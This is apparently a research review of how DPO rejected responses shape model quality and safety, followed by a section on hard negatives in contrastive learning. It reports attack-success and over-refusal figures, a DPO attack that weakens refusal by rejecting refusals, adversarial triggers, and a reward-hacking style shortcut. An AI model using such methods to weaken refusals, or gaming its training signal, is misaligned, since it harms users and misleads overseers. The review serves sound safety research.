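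Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, ran a much larger test. In one version they sampled 400 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and always chose the highest-scoring one. They then varied the position of the rejected response in the distribution of scores for that prompt:

| Rejected response | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
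| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |

The range is 20.7 points, about seven times that found by Pan and colleagues on the same benchmark. The large losses are at the extremes, and the choice makes less than a point of difference anywhere between the mean and two standard deviations below it.

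When the rejected response ranks near the top, it is so similar in quality to the chosen one that the model has difficulty learning what separates them, and the training loss barely falls. When the rejected response comes from the bottom, the loss falls further than for any other choice, but the model ends up worse. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to outliers. Their mathematical argument for it is weak because it uses the reward model's scores in the DPO loss in place of the trained model's log-probability ratios. Perhaps the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is odd in some way, so that learning to avoid it teaches little about ordinary mistakes.

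The number of samples explains much of the disagreement over very bad rejected responses. When Xiao and colleagues paired the best and worst of five samples, the win rate was 45.2%. It was 46.9% with 20 samples, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Pan and colleagues' worst tier is the lowest of five responses, so it probably contains fewer extreme outliers.

The benchmark can't explain the disagreement, because both groups used length-controlled AlpacaEval. The reward model is also an unlikely explanation. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of many samples and rejecting the worst of five. With a second reward model, results from this recipe still improved as the number of samples grew, before levelling off, but they didn't repeat the full comparison of positions with it. Their $\beta$ for this model was 0.01, a tenth of what Pan and colleagues used, which lets the model drift further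 from its starting point and may have magnified the effect of a badly chosen pair.

### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents strong evidence against Pan and colleagues' argument that the chosen responses effectively set a ceiling on the trained model. In a toy experiment, a model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with the same three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised it to 81.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses and gone far beyond both.

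The same thing happened with real tasks. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu-3 8B SFT, the starting model that Pan and colleagues also used, on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on the original Tulu 3 preference data, whose chosen responses come from much stronger models, gave a slightly lower average of 63.0. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on the Qwen pairs scored 36.1%, about twice the 17.8% scored by the Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses.

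Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were about as good as the starting model's own. A large gap did not always make up for weak chosen responses. Those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which were well below the starting model's level, helped less than expected from the gap. When the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were chosen over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, training made the starting model worse.

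Part of this is compatible with the small effects Pan and colleagues measured when they widened the gap. Their gaps may already have been past the point where more contrast helps, although the two groups' quality scales are too different to check. The results for chosen responses are harder to reconcile. The starting model was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The choice of benchmark explains some of it, since Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 tests and the chosen response had its largest effect on AlpacaEval. But it doesn't explain how a model could score twice as high on AlpacaEval as the model that produced its chosen responses.

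Varying the quality of the examples may also be less useful than varying how the solutions are reasoned through. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that correctness mattered little on either side of the pair when they trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions. Every combination, even choosing incorrect solutions over correct ones, raised the score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. On science questions outside the training topic, rejecting incorrect solutions was better than rejecting correct ones by about half a point, whichever kind was chosen.

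Cai and colleagues found a larger effect from varying which model wrote the rejected responses, all of which were wrong. They kept the chosen programs fixed and rejected only programs that failed at least one test. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 3.1 points higher when the failed programs came from a 3-billion-parameter model than when they came from the original 14-billion-parameter model. In another comparison, replacing the larger model's failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised the share of correct solutions from 59.7% to 63.3%. Pan and colleagues could not have found this effect, because their tiers sort responses by quality, not by source.

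Some of the difference comes from how likely the student was to write the rejected program. Cai and colleagues took several failed programs from the same source, matched them for length and the share of tests passed, and used either likely or unlikely ones as the rejected examples. Unlikely ones worked better, by 1.26 points in the clearest case. Rejecting gibberish added little beyond continued SFT for students of 14 billion parameters or more, so at least for code, a rejected response also seems to need some connection to the task.

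### Ranked by quality, not by harm

Pan and colleagues did not test refusals or resistance to attacks, and Khaki and colleagues warn that their own findings on helpfulness may not carry over to harmlessness. Better general quality does not reliably indicate better safety. In the experiments of Geng and colleagues, the Qwen pairs raised the model's benchmark average but lowered its jailbreak-resistance score from 90.1 to 74.7.

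The rejected tiers are also a poor measure of harm, because a reward model ranked the responses by overall quality. If a prompt asked for toxic-gas instructions, the reward model could put a garbled, useless reply in the worst tier and a fluent recipe several tiers higher. Choosing rejected responses from a different tier would then change how well written they are, but not necessarily how much dangerous detail they contain. A test of suppression would have to vary the harm in the rejected responses while keeping their quality about the same.

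The argument of Morimura and colleagues also bears on harmful outputs. If rejecting a few good answers does little harm because the model has many others, then rejecting a few recipes for a toxic gas may leave the model able to produce most of the rest.

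## Experiments on refusals and attack success

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built preference pairs in several ways and trained six models on each version. General benchmark scores hardly differed between versions, but the share of harmful answers differed severalfold. They were studying which model should write the answers, not whether the chosen or the rejected responses matter. However, two of their datasets appear to have the same prompts and chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones, so comparing them is close to the safety test that Pan and colleagues did not run.

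### Seven ways to build the pairs

The six models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each one on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then took 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset in which people have compared pairs of answers, and built seven datasets:

- In three datasets, an answer's source alone decided its label. The rejected response was always the model's own answer. The chosen response was the one people had preferred in SafeRLHF, an answer from GPT-4o, or an answer from a larger open model.
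- In three others, a reward model scored a pool of answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The pool held the model's own answers, answers from all six models, or answers from eleven models including GPT-4o.
- The last dataset was SafeRLHF's original human-labeled pairs.

Each model then went through DPO for three passes over the data, with $\beta = 0.1$. The test was the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. GPT-4o graded every response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success for the attacker. These are the attack success rates (ASR), in percent:

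| Chosen over rejected | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over own answer | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's over own answer | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model's over own answer | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best over worst from six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best over worst from eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
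| Human-chosen over human-rejected | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best over worst of own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Pairs made from the best and worst of a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) every time. For Llama-3.1, ASR ranged from 16% to 64%. The models' own answers also did better in a repeat with 10,000 prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF.

"Attack" is slightly misleading here, because the experiment is closer to a test of refusal than of jailbreak resistance. AdvBench consists of plain harmful instructions, and Wang and colleagues added no jailbreak to them, so the table shows how often a model complies with undisguised requests.

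The grading is also looser than the "only a 5 counts" rule suggests. Wang and colleagues print three responses that received a 5, all to a request for a malicious script. All three describe what such a script would do without including any code. These answers are harmful but vague, so the table partly measures willingness to comply rather than usable detail.

### How flat are the general benchmarks?

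For the general comparison, Wang and colleagues applied the same recipes to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and averaged scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Each model's average differed by at most two percentage points between recipes.

This evidence that pair construction matters specifically for safety is weaker than it looks. The general scores come from separate training runs on different prompts, so they don't show that the models with high ASR were otherwise just as good. All five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and Wang et al. did not use AlpacaEval, the benchmark on which Pan et al. and Xiao et al. found their largest effects.

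The averages also hide differences on MMLU and TruthfulQA that nearly cancel out. Mistral v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA when trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own, and 47% and 39% when trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs.

### The same chosen responses with different rejected ones

The comparison that bears most directly on the rejected response is between the table's "human-chosen over human-rejected" and "human-chosen over own answer" rows. Wang and colleagues do not single it out, so what follows is a reading of their results. They state that all the safety datasets use the same 10,000 prompts, and they describe one of these two as the original human-annotated pairs and the other as the original chosen responses paired with the model's answers. If those descriptions are accurate, the two datasets differ only in their rejected responses.

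Replacing the human-rejected responses with the model's own answers raised the attack success rate from 22% to 51% for Llama-2, from 27% to 64% for Llama-3.1 and from 41% to 68% for Qwen-2.5. The increase was between 27 and 37 percentage points across all six models. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the sampling error of such a difference is at most about 7 points with 100 test prompts.

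The reverse experiment keeps the model's own answers as the rejected responses and changes the chosen ones. Across human-chosen answers, answers from GPT-4o and answers from a larger model, the attack success rate varied by 14 points for Llama-3.1, 10 for Mistral v0.3 and 6 or less for the other four models. This is roughly the opposite of Pan and colleagues' finding for general quality, where the chosen response had the larger effect.

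So the strongest claim, that the rejected response hardly matters, looks wrong for this outcome. But for several reasons, this doesn't show that *harmful* rejected responses are what suppresses harmful outputs.

The most serious problem is that nobody checked whether the models' own answers were harmful. Each model had already seen 50,000 safety examples, so many of its answers to SafeRLHF prompts may have been safe. Labeling them as rejected would train the model away from safe answers. In that case the gap would reflect the damage this caused, and would be little evidence that rejecting harmful answers helps. Wang and colleagues report no ASR for the models before DPO, so readers can't tell whether the human-labeled pairs lowered the rate or the other pairs raised it.

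Style is another possible explanation. Both answers in a SafeRLHF pair come from the same family of models and are probably similar in style. The models' own answers, however, were much longer than the human-chosen ones and sometimes contained leftover formatting.

Other rows of the table support the unchecked-label explanation. In four of the datasets, a person or a reward model compared the answers before one was labeled as rejected. In the other three, the answer's source determined its label. For all six models, each of the first four datasets gave a lower ASR than any of the other three. Wang and colleagues instead blame the mixing of answers from several models. But the six-model and eleven-model pools are also mixtures, and so is SafeRLHF, whose answers come from models of three sizes. Mixing may still do some harm, since the models' own best and worst answers gave better results than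 either pool.

Pan and colleagues' theorem gives a partial reason to expect this. It shows that DPO behaves much like SFT on the chosen responses when the rejected responses are the model's own unfiltered samples. But the theorem requires every pair to keep a similar weight. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. The weights must have fallen too, so the theorem can describe at most the very start of that run.

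The rejected responses also seem to have changed harmfulness more than refusal. Wang and colleagues ran a second judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, the human-labeled pairs were better for only five of the six models, and usually by a smaller margin. In the unusual case of Mistral v0.1, 90% of responses after training on the human-labeled pairs had no stock refusal phrase, but GPT-4o gave only 4% of them a 5, and the average grade was 1.41. The model had apparently learned to avoid harmful answers without using stock refusal phrases.

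### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to how easily a linear classifier can tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. They trained the classifier, which scores a text by adding up weighted features, to output 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model wrote the rejected ones, nearly all the scores clustered at 1 or 0, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when the model wrote both, and DPO's training loss also fell slowly for these pairs.

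They interpret the fast drop in the other case as reward hacking, in which the model found a shortcut to a low loss. Suppose every chosen answer to the toxic-gas request has GPT-4o's polished tone and every rejected one rambles. The model can then rank all the pairs correctly by style without learning anything about toxic gas. DPO would also stop correcting the model, because once a pair's loss has fallen to 0.01, its weight in the gradient is also about 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting value.

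Low separability can also be a problem. When Wang and colleagues plotted ASR against the classifier's error for all the models and datasets, ASR was lowest at moderate separability. They suggest that pairs which are very hard to separate may hardly differ in safety, or may have contradictory labels. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that, for general quality, rejected responses from the middle of the score range worked best.

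This evidence is correlational. Wang and colleagues did not vary separability on its own, and the most separable datasets are also those in which nobody compared the answers. Either property could explain the high ASR.

They did try to find out which surface difference was to blame. They took the dataset that pairs human-chosen responses with the model's own answers, which gave an ASR of 51%, and changed one thing at a time:

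- Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%.
- Removing formatting debris, such as stray list symbols and speaker labels, gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 judged both responses equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

None of these changes clearly exceeds the sampling error. The starting figure is the same as for Llama-2, where the human-labeled pairs gave 22%, and no control came close to 22%. Length matching alone therefore seems unlikely to fix a badly built dataset, although some developers do control length. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, for example, describes dropping any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

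Style could still explain the high ASR despite the failed controls. Each control removed only one difference, and the length control matched only the averages, so the model could still have used tone and vocabulary to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Keeping only the pairs in which the model's own answer was harmful would have been a more useful control. If ASR had then fallen to the level of the human-labeled pairs, the unchecked labels would have been the problem. If it had stayed high, the mixing of sources would have been the better explanation.

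### Checking that the rejected response is harmful

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested a filter of this kind on SafeRLHF. They compared the original 63,094 training pairs with a subset of 5,406 in which one response was explicitly safe and the other explicitly unsafe. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on samples of increasing size from each and measured ASR under a published jailbreak. More data helped in both cases, but the filtered pairs gave better results.

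However, the filter removes pairs with an unsafe chosen response as well as pairs with a safe rejected response. Training on unsafe chosen responses teaches harmful behavior directly, so removing them could account for much of the gain.

The size of the subset also matters for interpreting Wang and colleagues' results. If their 10,000 prompts resemble the ones Guan and colleagues filtered, many of the human-labeled pairs may not have contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. Yet these pairs still produced far lower ASRs than the models' own answers did. This again suggests that rejecting unchecked answers did harm, and it makes clear examples of harmful output less likely to explain the gap.

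DPO on filtered pairs can work well against real jailbreaks. Guan and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the full filtered set. The average attack success rate fell from 41.1% to 2.7% under one jailbreak and from 28.8% to 1.7% under another, while over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%. They did not also train on the chosen responses alone, so their results don't show how much the rejected responses contributed.

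They also trained on pairs from one kind of harm at a time: cybercrime, physical harm or toxic language. The protection carried over to other kinds, and especially to a general safety test. This matters because the case for harmful rejected responses depends on a few examples lowering the probability of many other harmful answers. But the chosen responses could have caused the carryover, for instance by making the model more willing to refuse anything suspicious.

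The protection was also fragile. After Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples, the two jailbreaks succeeded 43.6% and 14.9% of the time. Models that had the same fine-tuning but no DPO were still much more vulnerable, with rates of 73.5% and 39.4%.

Some developers check both the chosen and the rejected responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes collecting answers to harmful prompts from five open models and using filters to keep safe ones as chosen and unsafe ones as rejected. The developers then drew one pair at random for each prompt. The dataset mixes responses from different models, which Wang and colleagues warn against, but its rejected responses were checked for harm.

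### Refusals that the model would not write itself

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of getting refusals for a safety dataset, both tried for Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili. In the first, people wrote the refusals, and the model's ordinary answers served as the rejected responses. In the second, the developers instructed the model to refuse and used its refusals as the chosen responses.

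They adopted the second scheme. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording very low probability. Training the model on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on refusals in the model's own words did not have these side effects.

The Index-1.9B result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that text from the model itself is safer to train on. However, training on text from other sources made Index-1.9B refuse too much, while it left their models refusing too little. One possible reason is that every chosen response in the Index data was a refusal, whereas many human-chosen answers in SafeRLHF may not be.

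The Index report gives no refusal rates or ASRs for either scheme. The two refusals in its example also differ in content as well as source. When the request is for instructions to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal is a generic apology, while the model's own refusal explains that viruses damage systems and cause financial loss, then suggests ways to protect a computer. The better results might come from that extra content. Since the two schemes differ in the *chosen* response, the comparison shows that the chosen response matters for safety too, but not which rejected response to use.

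### When the loss improves and the model still complies

Using harmful responses as rejected examples does not always teach a model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three attempts to use DPO on a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, two on an earlier generation of the model and the third on the current one. None of them stopped the model from complying with harmful requests.

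The first attempt used pairs from an existing collection, none of which the model had written. Training over-optimized and did not improve the model's behavior. The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs from other developers, in which a harmless response was preferred to a harmful one, and was no more successful.

The second attempt is the most informative, because its data were close to what the theory recommends. The rejected responses were the model's own harmful answers, and the chosen responses were refusals. A first run of 24 steps changed almost nothing. After a longer run of 153 steps, the model ranked essentially all the training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The answers it generated did not change even on prompts from its training data.

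The training figures suggest how this can happen. The average reward for the chosen responses was 0.85, and the gap between chosen and rejected was 1.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, a typical chosen refusal became about $e^{8.5}$, or 5,000, times as likely as before, while a typical rejected answer became about six times less likely. These ratios are for exact texts. A refusal that began with a probability of one in a trillion would still have only one chance in 200 million. Making one harmful text six times less likely also does little to prevent compliance if the model can comply in thousands of other ways.

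Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that, with DPO, a model that strongly tends to comply can learn from a small dataset to rank every pair of answers correctly without ever starting a refusal. DPO's training measures compare two complete, supplied answers, but when the model writes freely, its first few words largely decide whether it refuses.

They then used SFT on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, compared with about 1% to 3% before this training. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. These results took three rounds to reach. In an earlier round, general examples made up only about a tenth of the data, and the model refused half of the harmless test requests.

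The DPO and SFT runs differed in their data and settings, and the first two DPO attempts started from a different model, so this was not a fair comparison of the two methods. Menezes and colleagues also did not try DPO after the model had learned to refuse. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on rejected responses to create refusals in a model that almost never refuses, but they don't show whether rejected responses help once refusals are common.

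### Adding rejected responses after fine-tuning

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO to a model that answers in Hausa, a West African language. Supervised fine-tuning made its refusals more fluent. Adding DPO, with refusals chosen over compliance, lowered the false refusal rate to 11% while the model still refused every harmful test prompt. But DPO also undid the gain in fluency, and 94% to 95% of the refusals were low quality. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so a clumsy refusal can lower the loss as much as a fluent one.

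Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran the same sequence on several models using safety data in 44 languages. The DPO pairs came from each fine-tuned model's own answers. These are their results for models that had already received ordinary assistant training, in percent, on a test that translates harmful requests into many languages and adds matching harmless ones:

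| Model | ASR: before, after SFT, after DPO | Over-refusal: before, after SFT, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3, 3.0, 1.4 | 10.3, 13.4, 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3, 3.0, 1.3 | 23.2, 13.5, 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5, 4.3, 2.9 | 2.7, 28.4, 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9, 1.7, 2.0 | 4.5, 14.1, 5.3 |

SFT produced most of the drop in ASR for the three models that began with a high ASR. DPO most clearly reduced over-refusal, by 30% to 62% from its level after SFT. It also lowered ASR a little further for three of the four models.

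DPO's effect on over-refusal was less consistent on OR-Bench, an outside test. It lowered over-refusal for two of these models and raised it for the other two, although Neuwinger and colleagues judge that about a fifth of the test's supposedly harmless prompts deserve a refusal. They did not test continuing SFT for the same number of steps, so some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from the rejected responses.

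Developers can also target over-refusal by using needless refusals as rejected responses. But Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, found that rejecting refusals weakens refusal well beyond the training prompts, and that rejecting non-refusals has a much weaker effect. The Nemotron developers also reject over-refusals to safe prompts, but they combine these pairs with others that reject unsafe answers to harmful prompts, which might offset the weakening.

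Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested models against adversarial triggers, which are strings of text added to a request to defeat refusal. They found that models aligned with preference methods were far more resistant than models aligned only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But most of these models also differed in other ways, and several of the preference-trained ones had been extensively tested by human attackers. When the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways on the same dataset, the DPO version was no more robust than the SFT version, though they suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well.

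## Hard and random negatives in contrastive learning

None of these safety experiments varied only how hard it is to tell the rejected response from the chosen one. Researchers in contrastive learning have run many such experiments. Their models learn by comparing right answers with wrong ones, called *negatives*, which play much the same role as rejected responses.

### An anchor, a positive and many negatives

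An encoder is a model that turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to items that belong together. A search engine can then answer a query by finding the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Each training example has an *anchor*, a *positive* that belongs with it, and usually many *negatives* that do not. In search, the anchor might be a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the positive a passage that answers it. A passage on the history of bleach would be a hard negative, because it is close in meaning to the question but does not answer it. A football report would be an easy negative. When images have no labels, researchers often make the positive by cropping or recoloring the anchor, and use other randomly chosen images as negatives.

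The usual loss is InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In a common form it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}},$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and $s_k$ the similarity between the anchor and the $k$-th of $K$ negatives. Similarities usually run from −1 to 1. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of the whole line-up, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply that probability responds to differences in similarity.

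### Why hard negatives dominate the gradient

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how strongly training pushes each negative away:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_k} = \frac{1}{\tau}\, p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The push on a negative is proportional to $p_k$, the probability of mistaking it for the positive. At a temperature of 0.1, a negative with similarity 0.9 gets $e^{(0.9-0.1)/0.1} = e^8$, or about 3,000, times the push of one with similarity 0.1. If an anchor has one negative at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.1, the hard negative receives about 75% of the total push. At a temperature of 1, it would receive 0.2%.

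Wang and Liu also tested both extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, only the closest negative counts, and the model learned nothing useful. As it approaches infinity, the loss pushes every negative away equally, and the embeddings were much less useful for later tasks. Performance became competitive again when they kept the equal push but applied it only to hard negatives. This is good evidence that concentrating on hard negatives helps performance, because selecting them explicitly made up for a loss that no longer favored them.

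### The hardest 5% and the hardest 0.1%

In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) measured which negatives an image encoder needs. They trained the encoder on ImageNet, a large photo collection, without labels, then tested how well a simple classifier could name the object in a photo from the encoder's embedding. Accuracy was 67.5% when the encoder was trained with all the negatives.

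For each anchor, Cai and colleagues ranked the negatives by their current similarity to it and trained on only part of the ranking. Training on the hardest 5% alone came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy reached with all the negatives. The next hardest 5% alone fell 15 points short, and the 5% after that fell 47 points short. The easiest 95% fell about 5 points short. Cai and colleagues therefore call the easy negatives unnecessary and insufficient. "Insufficient" is a strong word for a loss of 5 points, though, since the encoder still learned most of what it would have learned from the full set.

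At a temperature of 0.07, removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3%. Many of these were photos of the same kind of object as the anchor, which makes them *false negatives*, items labeled as wrong that are actually right. Removing only the same-class photos from the hardest 0.1% gave 66.4%, which accounts for the whole gain. Removing only the different-class photos lowered accuracy to 63.7%, so even extremely hard negatives helped when they were correctly labeled. At a temperature of 0.2, which puts less weight on the hardest negatives, these differences nearly vanished.

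Face recognition researchers had faced the same problem years earlier. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system trained on triplets of photos: an anchor, another photo of the same person, and a photo of someone else. The loss required the stranger's photo to be further from the anchor than the matching one by a margin of 0.2 in squared distance. Triplets that already met this requirement did not change the model, so the choice of negatives mattered a great deal.

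Always taking the hardest negative was a bad solution. Choosing the hardest negatives from the whole training set would have selected mostly mislabeled and badly lit faces. Early in training, the hardest negatives could also make the model collapse, giving every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues found that it helped to use *semi-hard* negatives, which are further away than the positive but still within the margin. If the matching photo is at a squared distance of 0.5, the semi-hard negatives are photos of other people at squared distances between 0.5 and 0.7.

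*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for adjusting how hard the negatives are. The method gives more weight to negatives that the encoder currently places near the anchor, and subtracts an estimate of how many of those share the anchor's class. Compared with random negatives, it raised accuracy by 7.3 points on one image dataset and 3 on another. On a third, a slight gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. On sentences, it beat or matched the ordinary baseline on five of six tasks, but by small margins.

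Increasing hardness further did not reliably help. But accuracy kept rising with hardness until it levelled off when Robinson and colleagues used the true labels to choose positives, which also made the correction for false negatives accurate. Too much hardness therefore seems to hurt mainly because it brings in false negatives.

### Recent evidence from search

False negatives are a severe problem in text search. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) cites an estimate that 70% of top-ranked passages without a label are relevant. A developer who mines hard negatives by keeping the top unlabeled search results will therefore collect many relevant passages.

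Their survey compares results on MS MARCO, a collection of web queries. Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and the scores are averaged. Models trained with random negatives scored 0.261, and those trained with negatives mined by keyword search scored 0.299. Repeatedly mining negatives with the model in training gave 0.330, and filtering out likely false negatives gave 0.370. The figures come from different papers and partly from different underlying models, so the gains can't be credited to the negatives alone. The advantage was also smaller on tests from other domains, where the model trained with random negatives averaged 38.1 and the one trained with repeatedly mined negatives averaged 39.2. Plain keyword search beat both with 42.0.

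In a controlled comparison, however, putting extra weight on the most similar negatives lowered scores. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?*, tested eight training strategies on the same model, which matches images and text, with the same data and settings. The tuned baseline scored 65.1 over 36 datasets, and two methods that used the extra weighting scored 63.9 and 64.8. Two that only dealt with false negatives scored 64.3 and 65.0, and two that only grouped similar examples into the same training batch scored 64.8 and 65.3. A method that combined false-negative filtering, hard-negative mining and hard batches reached 69.0. Adding the extra weighting to this method lowered its score to 68.6.

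Li and colleagues explain that similarity measures how hard a negative is, not whether its label is correct, so giving hard negatives extra weight amplifies mislabeled examples as well as correct ones. InfoNCE already concentrates on hard negatives, which may be another reason the extra weight didn't help.

Many developers filter negatives by similarity. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes keeping the negatives most similar to the query among those that score below 95% of the positive's similarity. If the positive scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76, so a candidate at 0.78 is discarded as probably relevant and one at 0.75 is kept.

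A language model can be told to write wrong answers as hard negatives, which should avoid false negatives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* by training a small language model for search. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. NDCG@10 is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results, and Recall@10 is the share of relevant passages that appear in those ten.

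| Negatives for each query | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 62.81 | 72.72 |
| 15 mined by keyword search | 64.65 | 71.70 |
| Machine-written only | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| 15 mined and 3 machine-written | 63.05 | 70.25 |
| 15 mined and 3 improved machine-written | 66.55 | 74.09 |

Mined negatives gave better rankings than random ones but slightly worse recall, so even here random negatives were not clearly inferior. Machine-written negatives did very badly when used alone. The positives were ordinary passages from the collection, so the model could tell the two apart by writing style without learning what makes a passage relevant. When Zhang and colleagues mixed machine-written negatives with real ones, the model soon found the machine-written ones easy, and their weight in the loss fell by a factor of more than 1,000. But their gradients did not shrink in proportion, and increasingly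 pointed away from learning relevance.

This closely resembles the DPO runs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the model wrote the rejected ones, and the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. The resemblance makes a style shortcut a more plausible explanation for those runs, though it doesn't rule out the unchecked labels as a cause.

Zhang and colleagues improved the machine-written negatives in two ways. They had the language model list the requirements a relevant passage meets, then write a passage in the collection's style that breaks one of them. They also added a loss term that discourages the encoder from separating negatives by source. On the one benchmark where they tested the parts separately, NDCG@10 was 56.75 with mined negatives only, 57.61 with the better-written negatives, 57.11 with the extra loss term and 59.02 with both.

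### Negatives on the same topic

A rejected response normally answers the same prompt as the chosen one, so the closest parallel in contrastive learning is a negative that shares the anchor's topic. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares negatives from the same question with random negatives from other questions, using them to train an encoder that helps estimate how uncertain a language model is. The untrained encoder scored an AUROC of 0.679, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training without negatives lowered this to 0.650, while training with random negatives raised it to 0.705 and training with same-question negatives raised it to 0.759. Topic alone is often enough to separate answers to different questions, so the encoder has less to learn from random negatives.

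In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) varied the difficulty of both the positive and the negative examples. They wanted an encoder that places two political opinions close together when the same person would endorse both. Ordinary encoders often place opinions by their wording instead. In one example, where the anchor says that something should be legal, a near-copy with "illegal" in place of "legal" had a similarity of 0.87 to the anchor, while a statement that agreed with the anchor in different words had only 0.82.

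The near-copy is a hard negative, and the reworded agreement is a *hard positive*. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write both, along with easy positives that nearly repeat the anchor and easy negatives that disagree with it in different words. They trained on each combination of hard and easy examples, using the same 2,000 anchors. The hard test uses new triplets built like the hard training triplets, and the natural test uses real votes from 11 online deliberation datasets. Scores are the percentage of triplets ordered correctly.

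| Training triplets | Hard test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned encoder) | 48.3 | 65.2 |
| Easy positive, easy negative | 71.1 | 64.3 |
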